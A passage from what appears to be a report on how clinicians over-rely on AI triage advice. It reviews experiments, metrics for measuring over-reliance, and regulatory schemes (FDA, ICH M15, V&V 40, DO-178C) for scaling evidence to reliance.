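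Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning at 84.9% on average with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18 points. These averages cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where the advice was sound for both, the gap on the other three was about twice as large, or roughly 37 points for the first-choice diagnosis. It was probably larger still among doctors who looked at the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

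The 37-point gap is not an over-reliance rate, because the trial compared a group given bad advice with a group given good advice and had no group without advice. Part of the gap may come from good advice improving the other group's results. The same may be true of the mammography figures. Skitka's experiment had an unaided group, so its 41% is easier to interpret, although its participants were students.

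The doctors also had more than twelve minutes per case, so people can over-rely on advice even when they aren't short of time. The clinic's nurse has at most a minute, or 18 seconds under the two-hour rota. People may accept a model's output without proper checking when a task demands more than they can process in the time they have (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). Time pressure is likely to raise the rate at the clinic, though the trial doesn't show by how much.

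The participants most like the clinic's nurse were in an experiment by Morey, Rayo and Woods of Ohio State University, published in 2025. More than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely remotely monitored patients were to need urgent care. The experiment tested three AI tools on ten historical cases, according to TDAI, a data science institute at the university. Accurate predictions improved people's performance by 50% to 60%, and inaccurate ones made it much worse, according to *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, AONL's summary for nurse leaders. The task is close to triage, so the result is more relevant than those from flight simulators. However, with only 12 licensed nurses, the experiment can't show how much experience helps.

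### Accountability

Managers who worry about over-reliance often make someone answerable for the result. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this in the 1990s with pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. The pilots flew scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed to report a problem or gave misleading information. Imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance, but pilots who reported feeling accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

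The researchers found this second result only afterwards, by comparing pilots who already differed in how accountable they felt. Conscientious pilots may feel accountable and also check more, without one causing the other. The nurse's sign-off on each verdict is therefore not a good reason for the clinic to lower its forecast of reliance. When explaining their decisions, pilots also tended to remember cues that had not been there. A nurse who sincerely reports checking a message may be misremembering too, so interviews are a poor basis for a forecast.

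### The cost of checking

People check less when checking is hard. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that users defer to an algorithm more often when its output is harder to confirm independently. In summary-only use, the clinic's nurse has to open and read the original message to check each summary, up to 400 times a day, and will nearly always find no error.

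Making a check easy doesn't guarantee that people will do it. *Black Box Warning*, which discusses language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms, where the heart tracing is normally on the same sheet as the computer's reading. Clinicians still accepted about a quarter of the readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. This acceptance rate is lower than most of the laboratory results, and it is useful for comparison with them because the errors came from ordinary equipment and not from an experimenter.

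Language models also make errors harder to spot. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the models' fluent, confident prose leads people to mistake polish for accuracy. A summary that leaves out the heavy arm will read just as smoothly as one that includes it. Displaying a reliable confidence score might help, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that one is still difficult to compute for a language model. AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* suggests that confidence does affect people. It describes an experiment in which people diagnosed chest cases with help from a model that was right either 76% or 27% of the time.

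Evidence conflicts on whether explanations help people check an AI system's advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. But in an experiment covered by *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists received GPT-4's advice, which included errors, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five or a step-by-step argument, and those who saw the step-by-step argument were the most accurate. The radiologists also had the patient's text and images, so they could compare each step with the evidence. The nurse in summary-only use can't do that without opening the message, and would otherwise have to trust the system's explanation as well as its summary.

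Another way to make checking easier is to show people where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal with a numerical rating that averaged the assessments of three language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of physicians who saw the recommendations alone, though the true difference could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

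If flawed advice lowered these physicians' performance about as much as it did in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, the cues recovered roughly half of the loss. The clinic could do the same by having other models rate each verdict and showing the rating as a traffic light. But the nurse would then come to rely on the light, which would be green for an error that all the models shared. The clinic should treat the display as part of the system and forecast reliance on the two together.

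### When people ignore good advice

People can also rely on an AI too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to reject an algorithm's accurate recommendations or avoid using it at all. Ibrahim and colleagues list possible causes, including overconfidence in one's own ability and distrust after seeing a machine make mistakes. The clinic's nurse will see few of the system's serious errors but may see many false alarms, and so could become slow to act on urgent flags while still passing quickly over messages marked "not urgent".

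Doctors leave good advice unused too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, described earlier, in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians who had access to it. The physicians either failed to get good advice out of the model or saw it and didn't take it. Clumsy prompting may explain part of the gap, but it could not affect the clinic's nurse, who receives a verdict without having to prompt the model.

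The closest evidence from real inboxes is about a different task, using a language model to draft replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, some of them live pilots. In the pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and when they did, they nearly always had to edit them before sending. The drafts tended to be longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves and did not consistently save time.

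This is weak evidence that clinicians are more sceptical than the experiments suggest, or that the clinic has little to fear. A draft is useful only if correcting it takes less time than writing a reply, and these drafts often didn't save time. A nurse has much more to gain from accepting a triage verdict, because it spares them the reading. Editing is also weak evidence of vigilance, since a clinician may shorten a draft and soften its tone without noticing that the dose is wrong.

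People tend to use output that saves them effort, which could explain both the low use of drafts and the high acceptance of wrong verdicts. To predict reliance, the clinic should therefore ask how much work the nurse saves by accepting the verdict and how much extra work it takes to doubt it.

### A forecast for the three uses

The experiments give a starting range for message-first use. People accepted 25% of wrong readings from electrocardiogram machines and missed 41% of the events that Skitka's aid failed to announce, although the evidence was available to them in both cases. The nurse should do better, because in message-first use the nurse forms a view before seeing the verdict. Sánchez includes this order of work in a description of well-calibrated reliance, but presents it as a framework that no one has yet shown to improve patient outcomes. But the rarity of errors, the 400 messages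 a day and the other tasks competing for the nurse's attention raise the expected miss rate. A central forecast of 25% seems reasonable, with anything from 5% to 50% plausible. The 5% assumed earlier is therefore at the optimistic end, and it requires a nurse who reads every message first.

In summary-only use, the nurse can catch an error only if the summary still contains the sign of trouble. The over-reliance rate is then

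a = 1 − v × c

where v is the share of serious errors for which the summary mentions the warning sign, and c is the chance that the nurse notices the sign and overrules the verdict. If the message-first forecast is right, c is about 75%. The value of v is a guess, but it is probably low, because a system that overlooked the heavy arm when it judged the message is likely to overlook it again when it summarises. With v at one third, a is 75%. More favourable values, such as 60% for v and 80% for c, bring a down to about 50%. With v at 10% and c at 50%, it rises to 95%.

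The clinic can measure v before launch, without involving the nurse. It would run the system on old messages that turned out to be urgent, pick out the ones the system marks "not urgent", and count how many of their summaries mention the warning sign. If 8% of messages are urgent, the system misses about one urgent message in 80, so the clinic would need about 2,400 old urgent messages to find 30 errors.

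Unchecked use needs no forecast, because the over-reliance rate is 100%.

| Use | Central forecast of a | Plausible range | Error rate that keeps the number waiting to five a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message-first | 25% | 5% to 50% | 1 in 5,000 (from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) |
| Summary-only | 75% | 50% to 95% | 1 in 15,000 (from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 19,000) |
| Unchecked | 100% | none | 1 in 20,000 |

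The ranges are judgements, not statistical intervals, and another reader of the same experiments could defend different ones. They apply only to serious errors, where the system marks an urgent message "not urgent". The uncertainty matters most for message-first use, where the permitted error rate varies tenfold across the range, compared with about twofold for summary-only use. The safety of message-first use depends almost entirely on whether the nurse keeps reading the messages, so a badly run message-first clinic could be no safer than a well-run summary-only one.

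A cautious clinic would plan for the top of each range. For message-first use, it could then accept one serious error in 10,000 messages, twice the rate it could accept with no nurse. For summary-only use, it could accept only one in 19,000, barely more than with no nurse.

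## Measuring reliance and telling it from over-reliance

The forecast ranges are wide because they come from experiments on other people. The clinic can narrow them by testing its own nurse. It takes old messages whose correct answers it knows, attaches wrong verdicts to some of them, and counts how many of the wrong verdicts the nurse follows. The result depends on when the nurse sees the verdict and on which of several competing formulas the clinic uses.

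### Deciding once or deciding twice

In a two-step protocol, people judge a case alone, see the advice, and then judge the case again. Psychologists first used this design to study how people take advice from each other. In a one-step protocol, people see the case and the advice together and give a single answer. If that answer matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person followed the advice or would have given the same answer anyway. The two-step protocol shows which, because it records the person's answer before they see the advice.

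But asking people for a first judgement also changes what they do. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's findings from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had decided first. Those who had decided first revised only 5% of the judgements that conflicted with the AI's.

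A clinic will therefore probably underestimate reliance if it tests its nurse in two steps but then lets the nurse work in one. The two-step test suits message-first use, because the nurse forms a view before seeing the verdict. In summary-only use, the nurse sees the verdict without having read the message, so the clinic needs a one-step test. It can still ask other nurses to judge the same messages without the system. Comparing the two groups shows how much the advice changes nurses' judgments on average, but not which nurses changed their minds.

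### Two hundred test messages

Suppose the nurse judges 200 old messages in two steps, and the clinic has made the system's verdict wrong on 40 of them. The clinic chose difficult messages, so the nurse's first judgements are often wrong.

| | First judgement right | First judgement wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right (160 messages) | 110, all kept | 50, of which 35 corrected | 145 |
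| Advice wrong (40 messages) | 25, of which 15 abandoned | 15, all kept | 10 |

Researchers could summarise these results with any of six common measures. The last two come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023).

| Measure | Formula | The nurse's score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the advice ÷ all answers | 175 ÷ 200 = 87.5% |
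| Switch fraction | answers switched to match the advice ÷ first answers that differed from it | 50 ÷ 75 = 67% |
| Over-reliance rate (a) | wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
| Under-reliance rate | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 15 ÷ 160 = 9% |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice | 35 ÷ 50 = 70% |
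| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice | 10 ÷ 25 = 40% |

The switch fraction and the two relative measures require a first judgement, so a one-step test can't produce them.

When the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

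If the nurse thinks a patient can wait 60 minutes, the system suggests 20, and the nurse settles on 30, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the nurse ignored the advice, and 1 means the nurse adopted it completely. (The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down, and its formula for relative self-reliance is also wrong.)

### Why agreement misleads

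Agreement of 87.5% means the nurse disagreed with the system on 25 messages. If the system was wrong on all 25, the nurse followed only 15 of its 40 wrong verdicts and was right on 92.5% of the messages. If the system was right on all 25, the nurse followed every wrong verdict and was right on 67.5% of the messages. The over-reliance rate could therefore be anywhere from 37.5% to 100% with the same agreement score.

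Agreement is even less informative in daily work, where wrong verdicts are rare. If the system makes one serious error in 1,000 messages, a nurse who catches every serious error and otherwise follows the system agrees with it 99.9% of the time, while a nurse who accepts every verdict without reading anything agrees 100% of the time.

Final accuracy can mislead too, because it counts a needless phone call and a missed heart attack as equal errors and depends on how often the advice is wrong. The nurse's accuracy rises from 67.5% before seeing the advice to 77.5% afterwards, in a test where the clinic deliberately made the advice wrong on a fifth of the messages. The nurse ends up right on 91% of messages when the advice is right and on 25% when it is wrong. If the advice were wrong on only 1% of messages and the nurse behaved in the same way, the nurse would be right about 90% of the time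 and the system alone 99%. The nurse might well behave differently when errors are that rare, and real messages would be easier than those in the test.

Published experiments need the same caution. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice from a classifier that was right 86% of the time. The researchers picked the 16 test reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Participants were right on about 55% of the reviews after advice, but that figure is a poor guide to how they would do with the classifier's ordinary output.

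### Three definitions of over-reliance

On 15 of the 200 messages, the nurse was wrong, the system made the same mistake, and the nurse didn't change the answer. Researchers disagree about whether this is over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis narrowed 729 search results to 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and found three competing views.

Ten of the experiments use what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the advice with the final answer. By that standard, the nurse over-relied on the AI in the 15 messages, a rate of 75%. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who leave out every case where the person's first judgement and the advice agree. They argue that it makes a moral difference whether the AI's advice led someone to give up a right answer or the person would have got it wrong anyway. They define over-reliance as abandoning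 a right answer, which the nurse did in 15 cases out of 25, or 60%. The remaining two experiments use the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful. The advice led the nurse to correct 35 wrong answers and change 15 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 20 right answers.

The formula in the review's appendix gives another figure, 20%, by dividing the 15 abandoned right answers by all 75 initial disagreements. A vendor could therefore describe the same nurse's over-reliance as 75%, 60% or 20% without misreporting any decisions. A buyer who sees only the percentage should ask what the denominator was.

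The clinic needs the 75% figure to set the level of evidence, because the expected harm depends on how many wrong verdicts go uncorrected, and the patient waits whether or not the verdict changed the nurse's mind. The narrower definition is better for judging how the advice affected the nurse, who got 15 of those 40 messages wrong alone and 30 wrong with the incorrect advice.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

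The two relative measures are most useful together. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw the classifier's verdict without an explanation had a relative self-reliance of 72% and a relative AI reliance of only 30%. When the advice contradicted their first answer, they switched 30% of the time if the advice was right and 28% of the time if it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but the switching rates show that participants mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. The clinic's nurse switches far more often, 70% of the time for right advice and 60% for wrong, but isn't much better at telling right advice from wrong.

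Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose which advice to follow. They define the level of reliance as the probability that someone goes with the AI when it disagrees with that person's own judgement. For the nurse this is 50 out of 75, the same as the switch fraction. They then compare four scores:

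- R₀ is the score from always following whichever is better overall, the person or the AI. The system alone is right on 80% of the messages, so R₀ is 80%.
- R is the best possible score from choosing between the two answers case by case. It is 92.5%, because only the 15 messages that both got wrong are out of reach.
- Rₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person did.
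- B is the score the person achieved, 77.5%.

The gap between R and B then splits into two parts, each measured against what the best combination could add to R₀:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

The nurse sided with the system in 50 disagreements, the same number in which the system was right. A perfect judge would have followed it equally often, so Rₘ is also 92.5% and the reliance loss is zero. The discrimination loss is 15/12.5, or 1.2. A total loss above 1 means that the person did worse than R₀, as the nurse did by scoring lower than the system alone. Choosing the 50 disagreements at random would have given an expected score of 75.8%, so the nurse's judgement about which advice to take added less than two percentage points.

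By this measure the nurse doesn't over-rely at all, although the over-reliance rate is 75%. Both can be true because the nurse follows the system about as often as an ideal judge would, but on the wrong messages. A general warning to trust the system less would probably make the nurse reject more correct verdicts as well as more incorrect ones.

The 92.5% is a ceiling, however, because it assumes that a good enough reader could always tell from the message whether the nurse or the system was right. Guo and colleagues treat a figure calculated this way as an upper bound and obtain a lower one by grouping similar cases together. If the messages contained no clue, accuracy would be highest if the nurse followed the system in every disagreement, since it is right in two out of three, and the nurse would be relying on it too little. The right level of reliance also depends on how serious each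 kind of error is. The method scores decisions by the value assigned to their outcomes, so a clinic could count a missed urgent message as 20 times worse than a false alarm, which would favour more doubt about "not urgent" verdicts.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school entrance questions with advice from an AI, and found that most of the loss in performance came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. People also followed the AI more often than was ideal, but correcting the frequency alone would have gained them little. The original researchers had blamed over-reliance encouraged by explanations.

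Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, draws a similar distinction. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, considering only cases where the advice contradicts the person. With z as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve,

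d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here d′ measures how well someone tells right advice from wrong, and c measures their general leaning toward accepting advice (negative values) or rejecting it (positive values). The nurse's hit rate of 70% and false-alarm rate of 60% give a d′ of 0.27 and a c of −0.39.

Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and judgements about deepfake videos. People adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time, and kept their own correct answers against wrong advice 80% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. These people leaned towards rejecting advice, while the nurse leans towards accepting it, but neither can tell correct advice from wrong advice well.

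*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that measures of accuracy and agreement don't show whether a system's design changes how much evidence people demand before they decide. For example, a new screen layout might lead the nurse to want stronger signs before calling a message urgent. False alarms could then fall and missed emergencies rise while overall accuracy stayed the same.

### Do remedies improve discrimination?

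Making people decide before they see the AI's advice is one of the most studied remedies for over-reliance. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier work in which this reduced reliance on wrong recommendations. It also reports that one experiment found no significant difference in accuracy, and that experts who decided first tended to ignore an AI that was more accurate than they were. The results from the veterinary radiologists fit this pattern. On findings that experts seldom dispute, those who decided first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Deciding first took no extra time. With only 19 participants, these small differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

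Guo and colleagues found something similar in an experiment where people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Deciding before seeing the AI's prediction reduced the reliance loss but slightly increased the discrimination loss. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, not a significant difference. The AI alone scored 90%, and clinicians with only traditional resources scored 75%.

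Deciding first thus seems to make people follow less advice, good and bad alike, without making them better at telling which is which. That could still suit the clinic, where a wrong "not urgent" is more dangerous than a right one that the nurse ignores. But the benefit may be smallest in the most serious cases. The radiologists' tendency to follow the AI's flags was concentrated in findings that were not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings, those who saw the flag first reported 67% of what the AI flagged, and those who decided first reported 65%.

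In some experiments, explanations have the opposite effect and make people follow more advice, both right and wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But their effect on whether people followed advice was no different for right advice than for wrong, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations as without (38% against 40%). When most of the advice is right, following more of it can raise the overall rate. Results were slightly more encouraging in the hotel-review experiment. When the classifier highlighted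 the words behind its prediction, people switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, a wider gap than without the highlights.

Another option is to have a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decide when they disagree, so that nobody has to weigh the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues found this about 4.5 percentage points more accurate across the ten datasets than showing people the advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and the clinic's nurse would have needed a colleague for 75 of the 200 messages. The gain came entirely from cases where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. A clinic worried mainly about missed emergencies should hesitate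 to adopt it, or should treat a message as urgent whenever either the nurse or the system marks it urgent.

Raees and Papangelis report similarly mixed results. A remedy improved appropriate reliance in seven of the experiments they reviewed, worsened it in five, and had no clear effect in six. Remedies that made people think harder or offered a second opinion tended to help, while displaying the AI's uncertainty made no difference. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. The clinic should therefore test any remedy on its own nurse.

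### What questionnaires miss

Asking the nurse about the system is easier than planting errors, and 20 of the 22 experiments included some such questions. The answers are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI more followed its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Even answers that matched behaviour perfectly would have shown only how often people followed the AI, not whether they followed it at the right times.

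Opinions and behaviour can also change separately. Highlighting words in the hotel reviews changed how often people accepted right advice, but their trust stayed at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an AI label, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice. A clinic that surveyed those radiologists might have wrongly concluded that they would rely less on advice labelled as AI.

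Questionnaires are still useful for finding out why people behave as they do. The veterinary radiologists who decided first gave the AI lower ratings for usefulness, which may help explain why they so rarely changed their minds. If the nurse rejects correct verdicts, an interview may reveal that the display is confusing or that the nurse still distrusts the system after a week with many false alarms.

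### Long texts and agents

All of these measures assume that a piece of advice is either right or wrong and that a person either takes it or doesn't. The clinic's verdict nearly fits, but clinicians disagree about urgency, so the clinic should use messages that several clinicians agreed on or where it knows what happened to the patient.

Reliance on a drafted reply, a care plan or an hour's conversation with a language model is much harder to score. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a single answer can have accurate facts but faulty logic, and that people may accept one part and reject another. In a long exchange, there may be no moment of decision, because the model's early replies influence what the person asks next. The few experiments they cite on reliance on language models mostly avoid the problem by having people judge whether factual statements are true.

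Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the model's text survives into the final version, for example by counting edits or comparing the meaning of individual sentences. This measures how much of the text people keep, but not whether they should have kept it. They also propose recording whether people open the sources a model cites, since heavy use with little checking may be a sign of over-reliance.

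For tasks with no correct answer, such as career advice, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome. Over-reliance then means relying on the model and not getting the desired result, which may take weeks to appear. Luck can make this measure misleading, because a person can sensibly follow good advice and still fail, or follow bad advice and succeed. Guo and colleagues favour judging reliance by what the person could reasonably have expected at the time, but that requires an estimate of how good the advice usually is, which is missing in such tasks.

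Long texts are easier to assess when their statements can be checked individually. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes placing unsupported statements among true ones and scoring what people correct. Correcting an error counts as a hit and changing a true statement counts as a false alarm, so a person who strikes out everything earns no credit. Suppose a draft reply contains four planted errors and 16 true statements. The nurse corrects three of the errors and spoils two of the true statements. With so few errors, someone could easily catch all or none of them, which would make d′ infinite, so the method adds one half to each count and one to each total. The hit rate becomes 3.5/5, or 70%, the false-alarm rate becomes 2.5/17, or about 15%, and d′ is about 1.6. The paper recommends combining several texts for each person.

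The same scoring could apply to an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions. If the clinic's system also booked appointments and ordered repeat prescriptions, the clinic could measure reliance action by action, wherever the nurse's approval was needed. It could insert some wrong actions and count how many the nurse approved, and how many harmless ones the nurse blocked. This works only for mistakes that are visible in a single step. An agent can take ten reasonable steps towards the wrong goal, and the count would not detect the problem if the nurse approved each one. The clinic would also need to check whether the finished job was what the patient needed.

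### Choosing a measure

The clinic should base the amount of evidence it requires on the over-reliance rate for serious errors (urgent messages marked "not urgent"), measured in the workflow it plans to adopt. The planted errors should be about as hard to spot as the system's real mistakes, since easy ones would overstate the nurse's vigilance and very hard ones would understate it. If a fair test of message-first use found an over-reliance rate of 75% instead of the forecast 25%, the permitted error rate would fall from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 15,000.

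To choose a remedy, the clinic needs to know whether the nurse follows the system too often or at the wrong times. It can check this quickly with the two relative measures, then use the method of Guo and colleagues to estimate how much each fault worsens the nurse's decisions. A nurse who follows the system too often may only need to be told its true error rate or to decide before seeing its advice. One who follows it at the wrong times needs to learn where it fails, for instance that it is good on chest pain and poor on side effects.

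To decide whether to have the system at all, the clinic should compare the nurse's results with and without it, adjusted to the real error rate and weighted by how serious each kind of mistake is. Agreement is most useful after launch, because the clinic's approval and override logs already record it. A jump in agreement from 90% to 98% could mean that the system has improved or that the nurse has stopped reading, and the clinic would have to plant errors again to find out which.

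## Setting the level of evidence from influence and consequence

A measured over-reliance rate gives the clinic a target error rate, but the clinic still has to decide which tests, documents and outside reviews should support the claim that the system meets it. Drug regulators, aircraft makers and banks have faced the same decision, and each has a scheme that requires more evidence as people rely more heavily on a machine's output. The schemes differ on what counts as reliance and on who judges it.

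### Drug decisions

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about drugs. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers evidence on safety, effectiveness and quality, but not drug discovery or office work such as drafting a submission. A company following it goes through seven steps:

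1. State the question that the AI will help to answer.
2. Describe the AI's role and any other evidence that will bear on the answer. The FDA calls this the context of use.
3. Rate the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

The company accounts for reliance in the third step, where it combines two ratings to assess model risk. Model influence is how much the AI's evidence contributes compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome could be if the decision is wrong, based on the severity and probability of the harm. The company rates the two independently, so how it uses the model does not affect the consequence rating. Model risk rises when either rating does.

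The FDA illustrates the grid with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants an AI model to predict who is at low risk and can go home. Nothing else informs that choice, so influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so consequence is also high. Because both are high, model risk is high.

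An AI system inspects images of every vial of Drug B to check how full it is. The wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume independently in a sample from each batch, so the FDA rates influence as low and model risk as medium.

The FDA may ask for very little information about some low-risk models, but for high-risk ones it may ask for everything on a long list and more. The list includes the model's inputs and architecture, where the training data came from and who labelled it, how the company kept test data separate, and performance figures with confidence intervals. High-risk models should also meet stricter performance requirements. The guidance gives no numbers because the FDA expects to settle the details with each company in early meetings.

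If the evidence is too weak for the risk, the company can test more rigorously, add controls, change the model or give up the proposed use. It can also bring in other kinds of evidence to reduce the model's influence. The clinic can likewise find a better system or rely less on the one it has.

The guidance was still a draft in the autumn of 2026. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which runs to 20 October 2026, does not include it among the year's final drug guidances. Departures at the top of the agency may further delay the final version. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner and the chief AI officer have both left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads the FDA's agency-wide work on AI.

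The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common guidelines, has already adopted a final guideline closely related to the draft. The guideline, M15, covers computer models in drug development, including machine learning. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) took effect on 23 July 2026, and the FDA issued its final version in June. Under M15, developers rate influence and consequence as low, medium or high and justify each rating. Even a low-risk model must meet the accepted standards for its type.

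M15 and the FDA's draft can rate the same model's risk differently. Where influence and consequence differ, M15 allows whichever matters more to determine the rating. The inspection system for Drug B, which the FDA rates as medium risk, could therefore be high risk under M15. M15 also separately rates how far the developer's approach departs from what regulators normally expect.

### The engineering standard behind the grid

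Both documents take the grid from V&V 40, a 2018 standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). V&V stands for verification, which checks that a program does its calculations correctly, and validation, which checks that the results match reality. Engineers use the standard for simulations of physical objects. In a worked example from ASME (2026), a simulation identifies which size of a knee implant part is most likely to fail from fatigue, and a laboratory should then test that size. If the simulation picks the wrong size, the laboratory may pass the implant without testing its weakest version.

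V&V 40 doesn't set how much evidence each level of risk requires. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes it in its catalogue as a framework for applying "sound engineering judgment", not a step-by-step guide or a quantitative method. *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work*, an article from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, reports that the committee chose this approach deliberately. NASA's standard for models prescribes how thorough each activity must be at each level of risk, but the V&V 40 committee thought that each organisation should determine its own risk and take responsibility for it.

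The FDA borrowed V&V 40's method of defining the question, the context of use and the risk, then drew up its own list of evidence for AI. Its earlier guidance for device makers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), is final but applies to physics-based and mechanistic models. The equations in a stress simulation give engineers some reason to trust its results between the points they have tested. A language model's good performance on chest pain gives much less reason to expect that it will detect a mention of a heavy arm in a message about a prescription. An AI system therefore probably needs more testing than a simulation with the same risk rating.

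### Aviation tools

Aircraft manufacturers use many software tools to write and test the programs that fly their planes. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330 determine how much evidence the manufacturer needs about each tool. The amount depends mainly on whether engineers will verify the tool's output by the standard's ordinary methods. For example, a tool that turns diagrams into flight-control code needs no qualification if engineers review and test that code as thoroughly as they would handwritten code, but they have to qualify it if they want to skip some of that work because they trust the tool.

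DO-178C then assigns the tool one of five qualification levels, with level 1 the strictest. The level depends on how the tool could do harm and how bad a failure of the airborne software would be.

| What a fault in the tool could do | Catastrophic failure (software level A) | Hazardous (B) | Major (C) | Minor (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
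| Miss an error, where engineers also use the tool's result to skip other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work skipped | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At level 5, the manufacturer states what the tool must do and shows that it does so in the setting where engineers will use it, without anyone needing to look inside the tool. At level 1, the tool's developer must supply much the same evidence as for the most critical flight software. This includes the design, links from every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and tests showing that each condition in the code can by itself change the outcome of a decision. People who did not do the work must carry out much of the checking.

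The second and third rows show that relying more heavily on the same tool requires more evidence. A tool that engineers use to look for one kind of error in the most critical software needs level 5. If they then decide that its results are good enough to let them drop a different check, it needs the stricter level 4, although neither the tool nor the aircraft has changed.

DO-330, as written, would be hard to apply to the clinic's system. Its stricter levels depend on a developer being able to trace each requirement to particular lines of code, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no one can identify which of them are responsible for detecting a heavy arm.

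### Europe's AI levels for aviation

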